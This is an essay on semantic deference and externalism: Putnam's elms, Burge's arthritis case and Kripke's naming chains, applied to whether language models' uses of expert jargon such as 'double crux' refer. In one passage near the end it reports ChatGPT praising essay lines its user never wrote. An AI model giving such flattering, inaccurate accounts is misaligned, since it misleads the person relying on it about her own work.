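# How language models should handle terms whose meaning is fixed by expert communities

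## How a word can mean more than its user knows

People often use words they cannot define. A homeowner reports a dying elm without being able to tell an elm from a beech, and a patient repeats a diagnosis that only the doctor could explain. Another group, such as botanists or rheumatologists, determines what the word applies to, and the speaker relies on that group's usage. Philosophers of language have debated this reliance since the 1970s. The debate now matters for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because they encounter the jargon of every trade and hobby whose members write, and they can explain a term fluently with or without evidence of how those people use it.

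A *community-fixed term* is a word or phrase whose correct use depends on a particular group's practice rather than on the ordinary meanings of its parts. A reader may instead guess its meaning from its parts, sound and usual associations. This guess, called the *surface reading*, can be far from the correct meaning.

### Double crux and bikeshedding

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, uses "double crux" as the name of a technique for resolving disagreements. In CFAR's original description, one person believes A (say, that middle-school students should wear uniforms) and another believes not-A. Together they look for a further statement B on which they also disagree and which would change either person's mind about A. B might be the claim that uniforms soften class distinctions, since students can no longer judge each other's wealth by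 clothes. The first person would give up A on learning that B is false, and the second would accept A on learning that B is true. Each person therefore supplies half of an equivalence (if not-B then not-A; if B then A), so they have agreed that A is true if and only if B is, before anyone has checked B. The crux is "double" because two people share it, and "shared crux" would have been a clearer name. Someone who knew only the ordinary senses of "double" and "crux" might think of this meaning, but would have no reason to choose it over others, such as a dispute with two decisive points, perhaps one for each side.

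The parts of the word "bikeshedding" are misleading, since they suggest carpentry or getting rid of bicycles. Programmers use the word to mean spending a group's time on a trivial matter because it is the one matter everybody understands. The story behind it comes from a 1957 satire of bureaucracy by the historian C. Northcote Parkinson. In a retelling by the software consultancy Test Double (2019), a finance committee approves a nuclear power plant within minutes, argues at length about a bicycle shed, and spends longest on the coffee budget.

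On 2 October 1999 the Danish developer Poul-Henning Kamp applied Parkinson's story of the power plant and the bike shed to his colleagues at FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. They had been arguing for days, possibly weeks, over whether "sleep", a command that makes the computer wait, should accept fractions of a second. Kamp (1999), in *Why Should I Care What Color the Bikeshed Is?*, explained that people cannot grasp a power plant and so assume that somebody else has checked it, but anyone could build a shed over a weekend, so somebody always uses it to show that he is paying attention. He wished that people could build a shed now and then, and he did not care what colour they painted it. Kamp added the colour, which has since replaced the sums of money in Parkinson's version. His email seems to have made the expression famous but not to have created it, since he mentions readers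 who had already asked him about "this bike shed". By 2003 it was a standing joke on the project's lists, and Sobral (2003), in *bikeshed*, replied "Spoilsport" when Kamp offered a "no bikeshed" logo for any use except as the subject of a bikeshed discussion.

### Elms, beeches and the division of linguistic labour

In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam challenged two assumptions that most theories of meaning shared. The first was that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second was that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. If both hold, two speakers in the same psychological state must be talking about the same things.

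Putnam used himself as a counterexample. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he thought of both simply as common deciduous trees. Still, his word "elm" applied to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. If he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm, he would have been wrong. His ideas of the two trees therefore cannot explain the difference between the words. To answer anyone who insisted on a hidden mental difference, Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that its inhabitants have the two words switched. His duplicate there is identical to him molecule for molecule and thinks the same thoughts, but means beeches when he says "elm", only because the people around him use the word that way.

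What a word picks out does not always depend on experts. In another version, the lakes of Twin Earth hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam held that the word "water" already applied to different stuff on each planet, because each community used it for whatever was of the same kind as the liquid around it. So what a word picks out depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, both other people and the world itself. This general view is called *semantic externalism*.

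Putnam used the term *division of linguistic labour* for cases where other people fix the meaning of a word someone uses. People who wear gold rings, people who sell them, and the few who can test whether a ring is really gold all need the word "gold", but only those few need to know the test. The others can rely on them when in doubt. The method of recognising gold belongs to the community as a whole, much as running a steamship takes a crew. Putnam conjectured that every linguistic community has at least some words that work this way.

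A lay speaker still needs some idea of what a word refers to. Someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not acquired the word "tiger", whatever zoologists know. Putnam thought that a community demands at least a *stereotype*, a conventional and possibly false idea of the thing. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes. The stereotype of an elm includes almost nothing, though a community that cared more about trees could demand more. Putnam gave no general rule for how much is enough, and he left it to sociolinguists to work out in detail how lay speakers and experts cooperate. Philosophers dispute whether experts have the authority he gave them.

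### Arthritis in the thigh

Unlike Putnam's speaker, who is ignorant, the speaker in Tyler Burge's best-known thought experiment is wrong, so he is more like someone who trusts a surface reading. Burge, another American philosopher, built the case in three steps in *Individualism and the mental* (1979).

A man has many ordinary and mostly true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than cancer of the liver. He also comes to think that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, drops the idea and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

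Next, Burge keeps the man's life fixed up to the moment when he speaks to the doctor and changes only the society around him. The man has the same body and the same pains, and he hears and says the same sounds in the same order. In this other society, doctors, dictionary-makers and informed lay people also apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints, so his use of the word is standard.

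Burge's last step is to argue that the man in the second situation has no beliefs about arthritis. In his community the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, he has no other word that does, and it is hard to see where he could have picked up the notion. His thoughts are about some wider class of ailments. Everything inside him is the same as in the first situation, but the content of his beliefs is different, and only the community's use of the word can account for that.

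This goes further than Putnam's elm example, because his conclusion concerned only what words refer to. His slogan that meanings are not "in the head" left the impression that he and his twin have the same thing in mind. According to the review of *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge corrected that impression by arguing that the two have different thoughts, partly because their surroundings differ. The case also introduces *incomplete understanding*, in which someone uses a word well enough to make claims with it but is wrong or ignorant about what it means.

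McKinsey restates the argument and then asks whether it shows that the contents of a person's beliefs depend on the social and linguistic environment. One possible reply is that the patient had a private, wider concept all along and told his doctor something true. The best evidence against this is that he accepts correction instead of answering that he was using the word in his own way. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, take this as a sign that he wanted to speak as the community speaks. That seems right for this patient, but it limits the result to speakers who accept correction, and not everyone does. De Brabanter and Leclercq describe two parents who argue over whether their son is a geek, each with a private definition and neither willing to give way. They also note that the philosopher Åsa Wikforss rejects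 the idea of incomplete understanding.

### Names that pass from link to link

The elm and arthritis cases don't explain how a word passes from the people who fix its use to the people who borrow it. The American logician Saul Kripke had sketched an explanation for proper names in lectures at Princeton in 1970. *Naming and Necessity* (Kripke, 1980) argues against the theory that a name refers to whoever fits the description in the speaker's mind. Kripke observed that a passer-by who is asked who Richard Feynman is may answer "a physicist or something". That description fits thousands of people, but the passer-by still refers to Feynman.

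A description that fits exactly one person may fit someone other than the person the speaker means. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man named Schmidt did the work, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and was credited with the proof. On the description theory, these people have been talking about Schmidt whenever they say "Gödel". Kripke thought it was plain that they are talking about Gödel and hold a false belief about him. He also gave a real example. People know the mathematician Giuseppe Peano for axioms that, as Kripke had heard, Richard Dedekind discovered first, yet nobody who says "Peano" means Dedekind.

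Kripke instead explains reference by a name's history. Parents name a baby and talk about it to friends, the friends pass the name on, and a chain forms from speaker to speaker. A later speaker in the chain refers to that person because he belongs to the community that passed the name along. Reference depends on the actual chain, so he still refers to that person even if he forgets or misremembers where he got the name. Someone who learned "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator refers to the orator, even if he later comes to think he got the name from an acquaintance who uses it for a German spy.

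Kripke said that this was a better picture and not yet a theory. Not every chain of speakers preserves what a name refers to. A chain may lead from the name "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not talking about him. If a teacher makes up a story about a "George Smith" who squared the circle, and happens to take the name from a neighbour, the class may not have gained any belief about that neighbour. Kripke added that people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. He would not meet this condition if he gave the name "Napoleon" to his pet aardvark.

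The history of bikeshedding shows some of both outcomes. Kamp dated Parkinson's book to the early 1960s, several years late, left out the coffee, and made the dispute about paint instead of money, but the expression still conveyed Parkinson's point to a new set of people. Twenty years later, Test Double found people using it when a conversation had lost focus, or to ask others to stay on topic. This differs slightly from the original complaint, because a discussion can stay on topic and still be bikeshedding, like the quarrel over "sleep".

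### Reference, conception and ability

Putnam, Burge and Kripke all distinguish things that the phrase "knows what the word means" combines. *Reference* is the relation between a word and the thing or kind it picks out. A user's *conception* is the set of beliefs and associations they connect with the word. It can be thin or false without changing the reference. *Ability* is the user's practical skill in applying the word to the right cases and in explaining it.

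| Speaker and word | Reference | Conception | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, "elm" | elms | a common deciduous tree | cannot pick one out |
| Burge's patient, "arthritis" | inflammation of the joints | a painful ailment of joints and limbs | right about the wrists, wrong about the thigh |
| A passer-by, "Feynman" | Richard Feynman | a physicist or something | would have trouble telling him from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist |
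| A new programmer, "bikeshedding" | arguing over trivia that everyone understands | a meeting that has wandered off | spots typical cases, cannot say where the word comes from |

A speaker can also have one of the two abilities without the other. The new programmer in the last row can apply the word but cannot explain it. The opposite is common with "double crux". Anyone can learn to recite the conditions on statement B in a minute, but finding such a statement in a live argument is hard, and CFAR admitted that the search involved "some form of magic" that its instructors had not pinned down. A correct definition from a person or a machine is therefore evidence of the ability to explain the word, but only weak evidence of the ability to apply it. A wrong definition does not show that the speaker's word fails to refer. Burge's patient could be wrong about arthritis only because his word still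 referred to arthritis.

### Borrowing a meaning and trusting a claim

*Semantic deference* is using a word with the meaning that others give it, whatever one's own idea of it. It is easy to confuse with believing what those others say about the world. De Brabanter and Leclercq separate the two with an example from the French philosopher François Recanati. A student who knows only that synecdoches are a figure of speech learns from a teacher that Cicero used many of them, and repeats this. If Cicero's prose turns out to contain plenty of metaphors but no synecdoches, the student has said something false, so the word's meaning in that sentence was not the student's own thin idea of it.

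Recanati thought the teacher's understanding supplies what the student's lacks. De Brabanter and Leclercq disagree. In their view, the student relies on the teacher for evidence about Cicero but defers to the best experts in rhetoric for the meaning of "synecdoche". The teacher defers to the same experts despite knowing their definition well, so this kind of deference is not a sign of ignorance. Parents and dictionaries matter only indirectly, because the speaker expects them to pass on the meaning from the right source.

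Relying on other people for a word's meaning is separate from believing what they say, and either can occur without the other. A sceptic who thinks double crux is a waste of time must still use the phrase to mean CFAR's technique, or the scepticism isn't about anything. A traveller who believes a stranger's word that the last train has left is trusting the stranger about a fact, without relying on them for the meaning of any word. The difference matters to anyone who answers questions about a field, because a person can report exactly what homeopaths mean by a "remedy" without granting that remedies work.

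### What does the fixing

Communities fix the meanings of terms in different ways, and how a meaning is fixed determines what could show that a user is wrong. De Brabanter and Leclercq distinguish three sources of meaning outside the speaker: the nature of the thing, a definition set by experts, and the usage of the community at large. Kripke's remarks on naming suggest a fourth, one person's act of coining the term.

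Some terms, such as "elm", "gold" and "water", name **a natural kind that experts study**. The experts have the best current knowledge of the kind, but its actual nature determines what the term applies to. On this view, deferring to today's experts is a substitute for deferring to what inquiry would finally establish, since all the experts of a period can be mistaken. Putnam thought that Archimedes would have misclassified some metals as gold, and that those metals were not gold in his day either.

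Some terms get their meaning from an official definition. Burge's doctor, for example, can correct the patient with any dictionary and needs no laboratory. Experts who set a definition cannot discover that it was false the way a chemist can discover that a sample is not gold. They can replace it, and correct use then changes with it. For diseases, the boundary between terms fixed by definition and natural kinds is blurry, because some diseases turn out to have a single hidden cause and others are only a cluster of symptoms.

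Sometimes the person who coins a term stipulates what it means. Kripke's examples include Neptune and the yard. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as whatever was disturbing the orbits of certain other planets. The yard, by one account, began as the distance from King Henry I's nose to the tip of his outstretched finger. "Double crux" is a modern case, and its meaning can be checked in the coiner's text, though even that text can change. CFAR called the core concept fairly settled and the execution "in flux". Sabien's *Double Crux*, a somewhat different version in CFAR's later handbook, is labelled "preliminary/tentative".

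A group's shared habit fixes the meaning of some words. De Brabanter and Leclercq's example is "game", which people use competently although no definition covers all its uses. "Bikeshedding" is similar. Kamp's email is its most famous text, and the FreeBSD project included a version of the joke in its list of frequently asked questions, but neither has the standing of a definition. If enough programmers use the word for any digression, it will eventually mean that, and the only way to find out whether it does is to look at how they use it.

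A term's meaning can also change as other people take it up, and its coiner can't control how. The people who practise "double crux" may one day use the term differently from the way the original essay did.

### How a language model picks up a word

A language model learns how to use words from the contexts in which they occur. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in the 1950s that one can infer a word's meaning from such contexts, and Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, trace today's systems back to that idea. Software first cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments with no meaning of their own (GPT-4's splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics"), and the model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a body of text that can run to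 trillions of tokens. Each error adjusts the numbers slightly, and tokens that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Definitions help only if the training text includes them, and a term that hardly occurs there leaves the model with little beyond the associations of its fragments. When the trained model is in use, a mechanism called self-attention weighs the other words in the passage as it processes each one, so the model represents "bank" differently next to "river" than next to "loan". This passage is the model's *context*, which consists of the user's message, the conversation so far and any documents that came with it. A glossary in the context can supply a meaning that the model didn't learn in training. A search tool enlarges the context, because the model issues a query and other software inserts the pages that it finds. How much this helps depends on the pages.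 For "double crux", CFAR's own essay would give the model the correct meaning, while a page whose writer had guessed from the two words would give it only that guess.

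## The view that models inherit meaning from the text they learn from

Suppose a language model has seen "double crux" only on pages whose writers were guessing at its meaning, and it defines the phrase as a dispute with two decisive points. The phrase, as the model uses it, might mean just that, or it might mean nothing. It might also still refer to CFAR's technique, in which case the model's definition is false, much as Burge's patient's claim about arthritis was false.

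The best-known argument for this last answer is in Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), which draws on Putnam and Kripke to suggest that a model's words may refer to things because the words it learned from already did. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this view as one of three current replies to doubts that models' output has meaning. The second is that meaning lies mainly in the relations between concepts, which a model can learn from text. The third is that researchers should settle the question by studying what models represent internally.

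### Ants, a text message and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen begin with a contrast based on one of Putnam's. Ants crossing the sand at a picnic happen to form a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a friend who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. An onlooker can read something into the ants' pattern, but it has no meaning of its own. Luke's sentence is meaningful but false, since Gödel proved the theorem. Luke has said something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano.

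Some argue that a model's output is more like the pattern than the message, because a model that learns only from text has never tasted an apple and cannot sort apples from oranges. On this view, the model receives only the shapes of words, which do not determine what the words stand for, so its word "apple" has no connection to apples.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke is hardly better off. Suppose that everything he knows about Peano comes from a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He has no experience of Peano and can't tell him from Gödel. His one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, not Peano, but as in Kripke's case of Gödel and Schmidt, the name "Peano" does not refer to whoever fits the belief. Luke may also believe that people in Peano's day called him "Peano", but that could be false too. Both logicians could have gone by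 "Georg Kreisel" during their lives and received their present names later, and Luke would still be talking about Peano.

According to Mandelkern and Linzen, a word's reference is fixed by its *natural history*, their term for links of the kind Kripke described between a community's use of a word and the thing it refers to. A speaker can therefore refer to something despite having false beliefs about it. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because his use of the name traces back to Peano through the article.

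Suppose a model learns from the same article and generates the same false sentence. Like Luke, it has no experience of Peano and no true information about him, and its input was a word that people had long used for Peano. Their answer to the argument from shapes is that a model's inputs are words with histories of use, and those histories fix what the words refer to even if the model has no access to them. Luke has no access to the history either, and would describe it wrongly if asked.

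Two models could therefore produce identical text but differ in what their words refer to. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy imagine a model that learned only from ant trails that happened to spell English sentences, yet wrote as fluently as one that learned from Wikipedia. They present this as a criticism, but Mandelkern and Linzen can accept it. The ant-trail model's "Peano" would refer to nobody, because the word's history leads back only to ants.

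Mandelkern and Linzen's last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would probably say that he is talking about Peano, so isolation from the world does not prevent reference. But Izzy has a mind and wants to get out, so the example is weaker evidence that a system without wants or intentions could refer.

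### What the argument leaves open

Mandelkern and Linzen claim that one popular argument against the view that models' words refer fails, but they say that they have no decisive argument that the words do refer. They ask only about the words, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything in using them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give an example of a word that refers even though the machine that produced it doesn't. If a loose page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy refers to the poet, but the photocopier doesn't refer to anyone.

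The main open question is whether models belong to the speech community whose history fixes the words' meanings. Mandelkern and Linzen treat the fact that chatbots converse in ordinary ways as only a first indication that they do. Membership might require drawing the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Mandelkern and Linzen expect models to manage this, since models learn connections between words. Membership might also require the intention Kripke describes, to use a word as one's source used it, but they take no side on that.

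Specialist terms raise the further question of which community a model belongs to. In an earlier version of their paper, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) noted that a model may belong to many speech communities, because its training text comes from many, and that this could leave its words' reference indeterminate. They added that the same holds for people on a smaller scale. In the published version, they discuss the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where "kiwi" could mean the bird or the fruit. The natural way to decide is to ask which one a human speaker meant, but for a model they would look at the surrounding words or the model's vectors. Researchers had found that the vectors of BERT, an older model, form separate clusters for the different senses of an ambiguous word. That is reassuring for "kiwi", whose two senses are both common, but a specialist sense that occurs a handful of times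 in the training text may not have its own cluster.

### The dominant source of information

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, had already defended a stronger view. They agree with Putnam and Kripke that facts outside a system fix what its output is about, but they think existing theories are too closely modelled on human beings. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that rates a woman called Lucie as a high risk, so she is refused a mortgage. SmartCredit never points at anything and doesn't intend to use names as others do, so it fails Kripke's conditions. Cappelen and Dever propose removing the purely human details from such theories until an AI system can satisfy what remains.

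For names, Cappelen and Dever adapt an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A speaker's information about a person forms a kind of file, and the name refers to the *dominant source* of that information, the person from whom the most important part of it came. A file that came from Lucie is about Lucie even if everything in it is false of her. In Cappelen and Dever's version, a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. Their principle requires neither an intention nor membership in a community. They wrote it for SmartCredit, not for chatbots, so applying it to jargon extends it.

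Evans used the principle to explain how a name can come to refer to a different person. In his example, a youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village, and many years later a stranger settles there. The older villagers take him for the youth and call him Turnip. At first the name still refers to the youth, because most of what they associate with it came from him. As they get to know the newcomer, he becomes the main source of their information, and eventually the name refers to him.

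The same could happen to a technical term inside a model. A few bad pages about double crux would add misinformation to the model's file, but the file's dominant source would still be CFAR's technique, so the phrase would still refer to that technique. If most of the training text came from people who used the phrase for some other exercise, the model's phrase could come to refer to that exercise, whatever CFAR's instructors meant by it. Cappelen and Dever's view therefore makes a model's reference depend on the make-up of its training text, while Mandelkern and Linzen's makes it depend on the community's history.

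Counting pieces of information isn't enough to decide which source is dominant, since some matter more than others. Cappelen and Dever doubt that anyone can identify the dominant source without considering what the system's interpreters care about. They imagine a program that receives economic data for the whole United States and gradually comes to rely on the data from California. Whether its phrase "the economic outlook" is about the country or the state depends partly on whether its users care more about precise or general knowledge. This is a problem for jargon because a newcomer and an instructor want different things from an explanation of "double crux", so the same output might have to mean different things to them.

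### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues against the idea that a word's history is enough to ground its reference, which he calls naive externalism. He relies on a theory that every question of the form "Why P?" is short for "Why P rather than Q?", so a good answer must name something that made the difference. His example is paresis, a disease that develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis and in nobody else. A doctor can explain why John got paresis and José and Maryan did not by saying that only John had untreated syphilis. This answer names a difference between John and the other two, even though most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis.

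Mandelkern and Linzen can explain in this way why "water" refers to H2O rather than to XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth. The word's history on Earth includes H2O but not XYZ. But that history cannot explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than to oxygen. Everything that people have called water contained oxygen, so any chain that leads back to H2O also leads back to oxygen.

Ostertag then tries to repair the account by appealing to deference. A whole community cannot defer to itself, but it might defer to chemists, who don't call pure oxygen "water". However, a chemist who asks for a glass of water wants an impure liquid. Ordinary speakers would therefore have to defer to chemists' scientific usage alone, and a bare history does not explain how they single out that usage. Even in the laboratory, a chemist who needs a warm water bath will accept the normal mixture of isotopes, but "water" means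 something else in an experiment sensitive to isotopes.

The problem is at least as serious for jargon. Parkinson's committee, Kamp's email and a quarrel about the "sleep" command all helped to bring about today's uses of "bikeshedding", but the word refers to none of them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) contains a related complaint, that the appeal to natural history can make reference "look too thin".

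One could reject Ostertag's theory of explanation and say that an answer to "Why P?" need not rule out every alternative. He anticipates this objection, and seems right to reply that "because the word traces back to H2O" explains very little once everybody knows that the word also traces back to oxygen.

A better reply uses the distinction that Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, draws between fixing a word's reference and passing it on. The people who first used "water" were interested in the stuff they drank and washed in, and that interest could have made the word refer to the liquid rather than to one of its ingredients. Luke and the model later receive a word whose reference other people have already fixed. On this reply, naive externalism is false because causal links alone do not fix reference at the start of the chain. But those who borrow a word later do not have to fix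 its reference again, and models need only borrow it.

Ostertag could then ask what makes someone a borrower, and he reads Kripke as requiring borrowers to have an intention. He accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models could have such intentions, or if reference did not require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

### Names, kinds and other words

Mandelkern and Linzen's examples are almost all proper names and words for natural kinds, and Baggio and Murphy object that the argument covers little else. Every word has a history of use, but the histories of "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" lead back to concepts, not to things in the world. What words such as "here" and "us" refer to depends on where the speaker is and who is with them, and a model has no location for "here" to refer to.

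"Elm" clearly falls within the narrow class. "Double crux" is close to a name, since somebody attached the phrase to a particular procedure and later users can trace it back to that source. "Bikeshedding" is harder to classify because its chain leads to many earlier uses that differ slightly. Koch extends the argument from names to words for natural and social kinds, which would cover many more specialist terms, though Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this strategy needlessly controversial. The inheritance view is therefore well supported for terms that have a coiner or refer to a natural kind, but less so for terms whose meaning rests on habit alone.

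Baggio and Murphy also have a deeper disagreement with Mandelkern and Linzen. They think only people refer to things, and a written word just prompts a reader's mind to build a meaning. This would apply to Luke's message and to every library book as much as to a chatbot's output. But they see a danger in denying that a model's words connect to anything. If "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano stood for nobody, the mistakes in the biography would be mistakes only on some reader's interpretation. They suggest that a model's text can still be *about* electrons, for example, even though neither the model nor its words refer to them. That is nearly all someone needs to be able to say that a chatbot has misdescribed double crux.

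Baggio and Murphy add that a token such as "lessness", a fragment of "motionlessness", may not be the kind of thing that has a history of use. Lederman and Mahowald's photocopier example suggests an answer. A photocopier responds to ink, not words, but it reliably copies the words on a page, and the copies refer to whatever the originals did. If a model's processing preserves words in a similar way, it should not matter that its smallest units are fragments.

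### Names that a model makes up

Unlike a photocopier, a language model writes sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald first show that new sentences can still inherit their meaning. A program might take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replace the name with another drawn at random from its data. The result might be "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but perfectly meaningful, because the name gets its reference from one text and the sentence gets its structure from another. If a program instead drew single words at random, each word would be a copy of a meaningful one, but any sentence they formed would be an accident, like a sentence the wind had blown into the sand. Lederman and Mahowald think that modern models resemble the first program, because they reliably turn intelligible training text into intelligible output.

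On this view, a model has to inherit the meaning of a multi-word term separately from the meanings of its words. "Double" and "crux" each have a long history in English. If a model that had never come across "double crux" put the two words together by itself, both would keep their ordinary meanings, but nothing would connect the phrase to CFAR.

The inheritance view has difficulty explaining names that a model invents. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under it. It produced "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, took part in the French Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. Presumably no training text uses it for him, so the model had no reference to inherit. They also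 propose a harder test in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, so that even the things named did not exist before. They expected models to pass but left the question of how reliably to later work.

Perhaps the reference comes from some human being other than the writers of the training text. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

| Whose attitudes might supply the reference | Lederman and Mahowald's objection |
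|---|---|
| the people whose feedback refined the model | models without such feedback could probably do the task well enough too |
| the model's builders, as with a thermometer that shows a temperature nobody has ever thought of | one team could build a model as a chatbot and another could build the same model to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first produced meaningful text |
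| the user who wrote the prompt | a random process could produce the same prompt by chance, and the answer would still seem to refer |
| the reader of the answer | a reader can understand a sentence that the wind has written in sand just as well, though it has no meaning |

They find the last of these the most promising and associate it with Cappelen and Dever. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* instead argues that designers' intentions play a role, and denies that models' uses of names belong to human chains of communication.

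Lederman and Mahowald themselves suggest that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. They appeal to interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They argue that anyone who thinks this theory might be true should count the invented names as some evidence that models have intentions.

Koch allows that a model could in principle introduce a name by giving a description, whose words could inherit their reference in the usual way. This would be a less dramatic explanation of how "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, but GPT-4's clues do not single him out. Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee and went to the guillotine with him, and another clue, about a famous pamphlet defending the third estate, fits Sieyès best. If the name refers only to Robespierre, something besides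 the clues must make it so. Lederman and Mahowald also mention the option of denying that the name refers to anyone, but they think this has significant drawbacks.

Most jargon avoids this problem, since a community was using the term before the model did. But a term that no community uses has no history for the model to inherit. If a user makes up a phrase and asks what it means, a model that explains it fluently would in effect be inventing a meaning.

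### Using a term correctly and explaining it wrongly

Suppose a user asks about "double crux" and the model's training text never contained the phrase. Koch points out that a chatbot could pick up a name from a user's message and inherit its reference, though only for that conversation, because most chatbots do not add users' messages to their training data. On the inheritance view, the phrase in the model's answer therefore refers to CFAR's technique. If the answer describes a dispute with two decisive points, it is false in the way that Luke's message was false. The model might also use the phrase correctly, as in "Try a double crux before the meeting", without any information about what the technique requires people to do.

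Reference of this kind requires very little. Luke got it from one false sentence, and a photocopier can produce words that have it by accident. Lederman and Mahowald state that a system needs neither understanding nor knowledge of the world to produce meaningful text. So even if a model's term refers to the right thing, that is no evidence that the model grasps the term.

Inherited reference explains why a bad definition counts as an error. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reach a similar conclusion from the social conventions behind human language. They call meaning "a low bar" and say that finding it in a chatbot's output does not endorse that output. In one of their examples, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays, and it praised lines she had never written. Her complaint made sense only because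 the chatbot's words were about her essays. Likewise, a wrong account of double crux is wrong by CFAR's usage, and the model has no private meaning that would make it true.

Someone who rejects the inheritance view will say that the model's account was never about CFAR's technique. Whether or not that is right, a user who follows the account will run the meeting badly. Testing whether the model grasps the term would require giving it a real disagreement between two people and seeing whether it can find a statement that would change either person's mind.

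## The view that deferring takes an intention models lack

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions. They argue that language models cannot have such intentions, and conclude that a chatbot's sentences have no meaning of their own, however useful they are. They accept that a photocopy of a book is as meaningful as the book, because its text comes from an author who had the intentions, but deny that anything similar holds for language models. If they are right, a model's bad account of double crux isn't false, because it isn't about anything.

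### A bat stuck in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an example to argue that meaning needs intentions. A woman called Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that the thing in the window is an animal. Everyone around her can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take "bat" in that sense, which would make her sentence true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, however, and they infer that her intention decides what "bat" means here.

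They find the same dependence in pronouns and in words such as "tall". In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" seems to refer to Maya until the reader learns that Sita has poor eyesight and can see that far only with her red glasses. A 130-centimetre boy is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being.

The argument so far might show only that intentions are needed to settle ambiguities, in which case a model could still use unambiguous words meaningfully. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore extend it to all words. Marks on a page have no meaning in themselves, and a community could adopt any of infinitely many conventions for them. Something has to tie a particular use to one set of conventions, and they think the speaker's intention does this. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British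 English, so the speaker's intention determines which English she is speaking. But this has limits, and in Toronto Sita cannot use the sentence to talk about a car, because she has no reason to expect Canadians to understand her.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only *implicit* intentions, since children speak well without thinking about conventions. Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak, she intends to talk about the animal, whether or not she could say so.

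### What a model does with "bat"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit intentions. The software that cuts text into tokens selects frequent strings of characters rather than units of meaning, so the model never learns from it which units are meaningful. Each token gets a single identifying number, and they infer that the model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. Engineers have trained the same type of network on images, brain scans and proteins, and nothing in the vectors identifies the data as language. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

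They also compare how Sita and a model would answer someone who asks how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita thinks of the two places, remembers that the F train stops near the university, and says so. A model stores only statistics about fragments such as "Ja", "ck" and "son", and picks each token partly at random. Sita may also choose among several wordings, but they all express the same belief, whereas the model's options can lead to incompatible answers.

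The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step of processing, before self-attention adjusts the vector to its context. Stone and Stojnić use the word "racket" to explain how a model learns to make this adjustment. In training, the model gets better at predicting the words around "racket" if it represents the word differently near "serve" and "tennis" than near "din" and "banging", so its vectors for the two uses become more different. The studies they cite as evidence date from 2019 and 2021 and examined BERT, which reads the words on both sides of a term. A chatbot writing an answer has only the words that came before, so those results do not show how well it separates two senses.

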